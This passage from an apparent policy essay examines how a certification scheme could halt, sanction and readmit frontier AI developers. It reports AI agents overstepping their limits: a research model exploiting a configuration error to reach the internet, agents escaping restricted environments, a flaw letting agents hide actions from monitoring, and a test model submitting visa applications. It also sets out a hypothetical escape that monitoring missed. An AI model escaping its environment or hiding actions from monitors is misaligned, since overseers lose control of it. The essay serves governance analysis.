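Excluding a model can increase the danger if its customers move to a riskier one. Suppose an excluded model has a risk of 3 per customer, certified alternatives have a risk of 1, and uncertified foreign models have a risk of 5. If a quarter of the customers choose a foreign model and the rest choose a certified one, the average risk falls from 3 to 2. If three quarters choose a foreign model, it rises to 4. A scheme therefore needs enough good certified alternatives before it excludes a popular model.

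#### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, has done this with its latest model, and the company's founder argues that broad access makes AI more secure than technical barriers do. Ball thinks the benefits of open models, including more open research, probably outweigh the additional risks for now. But he accepts that users can remove a published model's safeguards, often with very little computing power, and that its developer often cannot monitor how they use it.

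For these models, exclusion has to come before release. Entrust's old certificates eventually expired after Google removed it, but copies of a published model don't expire. A scheme could still punish the developer, for example by refusing to certify its next model, and cloud companies could refuse to host the published one. Neither step would affect copies that people had already downloaded to their own machines. A grace period after release would therefore do nothing to contain the danger from a published model, however severe the eventual sanction.

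## Setting stages and deadlines for AI developers

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can still repair or withdraw it after release, so a scheme could allow some time to fix a fault. Under the Bangladesh protocol, a factory might have ten months between the first letter and exclusion, but a frontier developer could replace the faulty model several times in that period.

### How many models fit into a grace period

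Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of how capable each model is. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead on this index and held it for a median of about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change three or four times during a six-month grace period.

Epoch AI counts any rise in the score as a new lead, which makes progress look somewhat faster than it was. In October 2025, for example, GPT-5 Pro overtook GPT-5 by half a point, although each score was uncertain by several points. OpenAI made both models, so the lead did not pass to another company.

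How often a developer replaces its own models matters more for a grace period. According to the same data, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025 and its third successor on 28 May 2026. If a scheme had found a fault in Opus 4.5 at launch and given Anthropic six months to fix it, the deadline would have fallen four days before the third successor came out.

A deadline should apply to the developer, not the model. Otherwise the developer could retire the old model, have the case closed, and get a new grace period for the next one. If the fault lies in the developer's security or monitoring, it will probably affect the next model too.

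Long grace periods also weaken the threat of exclusion. With an illustrative discount factor of 0.9 per month, the earlier inequality implies that a two-month grace period leaves 81% of the deterrent and a six-month one leaves 53%. That factor describes a very impatient developer, which values a dollar received in a year at 28 cents today. With a factor of 0.97, a six-month grace period would leave 83%. Anthropic has signed contracts for computing power that run until 2036, so it may be fairly patient.

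The better argument for short deadlines is that the danger continues until the developer fixes the fault. Suppose poor security gives thieves a 1% chance each week of stealing a dangerous model. The chance of a theft is then about 8% over two months and 23% over six months.

Some official deadlines for AI are already short. PPC Land (2026) reports that a June executive order lets developers submit models for voluntary federal review up to 30 days before release. The signatories of the White House Accord have until the end of December to hire outside auditors, but *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that they have no deadline for finishing an audit or fully implementing the safeguards.

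### Faults that can wait and faults that cannot

Whether a fault can wait depends on whether it could cause serious harm before the deadline, and whether anyone could undo that harm. A late risk report or a missing training record rarely causes harm by itself. A scheme could give a developer two months to fix such faults and publish the developer's name if it misses an interim deadline.

Two months is too long if a model escapes its test environment, or if a developer has inadequate security for a model that could help people make biological weapons. Nobody can recover every copy of a stolen model. Developers should therefore first halt the dangerous activity immediately, then resume it in stages. The Bangladesh programme similarly keeps dangerous boilers out of use until the factory repairs them.

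A halt also removes the developer's usual incentive to delay. Suppose a repair costs $60 million. With a monthly discount factor of 0.9, putting it off for a month saves the developer about $6 million. But if the halt costs $1 million a day in lost sales, that month also costs $30 million. The developer has a strong reason to hurry, and perhaps to cut corners, so someone else should check the repair.

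#### OpenAI's 11-day pause

In September 2026, an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models.

During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them move between systems and reach the internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

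So a leading developer can stop, look for related faults and restart within two weeks. If a scheme had simply given OpenAI a deadline to correct the original error, OpenAI might have met it without finding the others. But OpenAI itself decided when it was safe to restart.

An outside check would have been useful. In a separate review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

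#### Borderline faults

Some missing documents are urgent problems. If a developer has no record of testing a model for dangerous capabilities, outsiders can't tell whether the model has them. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published three days before it resumed training, argues that developers should not continue any frontier reinforcement learning run without structured safety documentation. Ideally this would be a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about the risks like those used in aviation and nuclear power. If a scheme adopted this rule, a missing safety case would stop a training run, while a late quarterly report would not.

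Assessors and developers will also disagree about whether a safeguard is good enough. In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) proposed a plan for federal regulation, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, under which the developer would have to halt further development or deployment until the parties resolved the dispute. Such a halt is reasonable if an independent assessor raises the dispute, but if a competitor could raise it, developers might use safety complaints to stop each other's work.

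### A hypothetical case, from finding to readmission

The following example is hypothetical, and no existing AI scheme has these rules. A standards body certifies five developers. It assigns assessors to them and pays the assessors from a common fund. A panel of three people with no ties to any developer makes the main decisions. Each developer has agreed by contract to obey an order to halt. Each of its largest customers has separately agreed not to buy its new models while its certificate is suspended, and its insurer has separately agreed not to insure them during that time.

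One Monday, an assessor reading the records of a developer's training run discovers that an agent reached the internet four days earlier through a misconfigured server. The developer's monitoring did not raise an alarm. The assessor also notices that the developer's quarterly risk report is three weeks late.

The late report follows the slow route, and the escape follows the fast one. If the developer doesn't file the report within two weeks, the body publicly announces the delay. If the report is still missing after two months, the body suspends the certificate.

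| Day | What happens | What the developer may do | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Halt | Sell its older models, but not train or use the new one | The body's duty officer, on the assessor's evidence |
| 3 | Review of the halt and suspension of the certificate | The same | The panel |
| 10 | Appeal | The same | Three people who took no part in the first decision |
| 14 | Repair plan and safety case | Run the new model on isolated machines to test repairs | The assessor |
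| 28 | First test, which the developer fails | The same | A second assessor |
| 42 | Second test, which it passes | Resume training without internet access, but not release the model | The panel, on the second assessor's evidence |
| 84 | Readmission | Release the model, with extra inspections for six months | The panel |

The duty officer can act within hours because the halt lapses after three days unless the panel confirms it. This gives the panel time to read the evidence without leaving one official in control for weeks.

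On appeal, the developer argues that the agent only opened a harmless web page. The appeal panel hears both sides, upholds the halt because the monitoring would have missed a harmful action too, and publishes its reasons. The halt stays in force during the appeal, so the developer would have lost ten days of training even if the halt had been a mistake.

The second assessor comes from a different organisation, so that nobody has to admit to having approved a bad repair plan. In the first test, the developer's agents find another way out of the test environment. The developer fixes this and passes two weeks later. It then trains the model for six weeks under normal conditions to show that the monitoring also works outside a test.

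Training stops for six weeks, and the whole process takes twelve weeks. A developer about to take the lead would probably lose its turn as the leader, which is a substantial penalty even though the body has not fined it or taken away any existing customers.

If the developer refuses to halt, or has not passed the test by day 90, the panel excludes it. Customers sign no new contracts with it and have three months to move their existing work, much as website owners had time to replace their certificates when Google removed Symantec. The developer can apply to return by submitting a new repair plan and passing the same tests. If the fault affected a model already on sale, customers would have to stop using that model immediately, so the duty officer would need stronger evidence before ordering a halt.

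### The phased public plan

ARI would give most of these jobs to the federal government. A regulator would set minimum standards for developers' safety frameworks, check whether the frameworks met those standards and whether developers followed them, and impose penalties. The standards could become stricter over time but could never reduce the margin of safety. Developers could therefore no longer avoid a breach by weakening their own rules.

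The plan has three phases:

1. The government conducts every examination.
2. For each type of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control, a private verifier chosen by the developer also examines it.
3. Two private verifiers do most of this work, one chosen by the developer and the other assigned by the government.

These phases change who examines developers, but they don't give a developer that breaks the rules a grace period. They have no dates because ARI doubts that enough good verifiers exist today and accepts that they may never appear. The government would move to the next phase for a type of risk only when an official certified that there was enough capacity. Even in the third phase, the government would still do some examinations itself and would always decide whether a framework was adequate.

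Having two verifiers could reveal a lenient one, since a marked difference between their results would prompt a review. ARI also wants developers to pay verifiers through a fund run by the regulator, and wants to limit the share of income a verifier can get from any one developer. That limit would be hard to set with only a few developers. A verifier whose income comes equally from five developers gets 20% from each, so a 15% limit would force it to take on other work.

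In an emergency, senior officials could order an immediate halt. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 lasted 18 days without such a review. Under ARI's plan, the government would have had to defend them in court within days or let them lapse.

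ARI expects frameworks to include conditions for stopping development, but its plan has no timetable for a halted developer's repairs, retesting or gradual return. The stages in the hypothetical case could provide one. A federal law could also solve the private body's biggest problem by making participation compulsory.

### Objections to staged compliance for AI

#### Large developers can afford it more easily

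If assessments and paperwork cost $10 million a year, they would take 0.05% of revenue for a developer with sales of $20 billion, but 10% for one with sales of $100 million. Established companies might welcome rules that keep smaller competitors out.

A size threshold would help. ARI would cover only developers that had begun or completed training a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. But this threshold can miss dangerous models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, trained its V4 Pro model with just under a tenth as many calculations. The model scored about the same as GPT-5, released eight months earlier. ARI accepts this problem and wants the regulator to review the threshold regularly and eventually base it on what models can do.

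The body could also charge fees in proportion to revenue, but this would not help a small company survive a halt. During a six-week halt, Google could keep selling other products, while a start-up with one unfinished model might run out of money. Faster retests for small developers would reduce that risk without lowering the standard.

#### An excluded developer is harder to watch

If assessors left an excluded AI developer, as the council's staff leave excluded factories in Bangladesh, they might be unable to monitor the company that most needed it. The developer could also keep using a dangerous model internally, where customers would not see it.

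A contract could keep assessors in place for a year after exclusion and require a large deposit, which the developer would lose if it locked them out. This would probably work if the company wanted to return, but one that had given up on the scheme might accept losing the deposit. ARI's plan handles this better, because a developer could not escape federal examination by leaving a private body, and the rules would also cover models it used only internally. A private scheme should therefore at least be allowed to pass its records to a regulator when it excludes a developer.

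#### Developers may hide incidents

An immediate halt gives a developer a strong reason to hide an escape. Suppose reporting one leads to a six-week halt. If the developer hides the escape and the body finds out, the developer faces the same halt plus a 26-week ban on releasing new models. The developer then expects to lose less time by hiding the escape if the chance of discovery is below about 19% (6 divided by 32). With a 10% chance, the expected loss from hiding it is only about three weeks.

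The body can encourage honesty by punishing concealment more heavily or detecting it more often. ARI proposes legal protection for whistleblowers, penalties for knowingly false statements in developers' filings, and no penalty for a truthful disclosure alone. However, a halt harms a developer just as much whether or not it is called a penalty. The body should therefore end a halt as soon as the developer passes its tests, and add time only for concealment.

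Some incidents are also hard to hide because they affect other organisations. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them could have alerted a standards body.

The US government has begun to demand reports too. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump's AI task force told developers in October to report incidents. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) links the task force's first action to an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. But a company cannot report an escape that its monitoring missed, so assessors would still have to search the records themselves.

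#### Five firms will not expel one of their own

The earlier model of the scheme's choice supports this objection, at least for exclusion.

A halt harms the scheme much less than an expulsion, because the developer stays a member, pays its fees and serves its existing customers. If a halt does the scheme as much harm as losing one member's compliance, it is worthwhile when backing down would lead more than a quarter of the other members to stop complying. So the scheme could use halts in cases where it would never expel anyone. An independent panel would also make it harder for members to protect each other.

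A developer that ignores a halt must still face exclusion. OpenAI's pauses suggest that a developer will tolerate a short interruption, but OpenAI chose those pauses itself. Nobody knows whether a leading developer would obey an outsider's order to stop for six weeks while its competitors caught up, so the customers and the insurer have to commit to exclusion in advance.

#### A private scheme may delay a law

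Companies that already have a private scheme can tell lawmakers that regulation is unnecessary. The day after the White House Accord, Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the administration as choosing a light approach despite growing calls for regulation.

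The accord may not have caused that choice, since the administration had already shown little interest in a binding law. But weak commitments can look more substantial than they are. In December the signatories agreed on dates, with no penalty for missing them, yet Semafor, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), judged that the meeting "adds heft to the agreement".

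A private body could reduce this risk by publishing every missed deadline, so lawmakers could see where voluntary compliance had failed. It could also design its procedures so that a regulator could later take over the work of the duty officer and the panel. Members could promise not to lobby against a law that made the same rules compulsory, but that promise would be hard to enforce, especially if they lobbied through trade associations.
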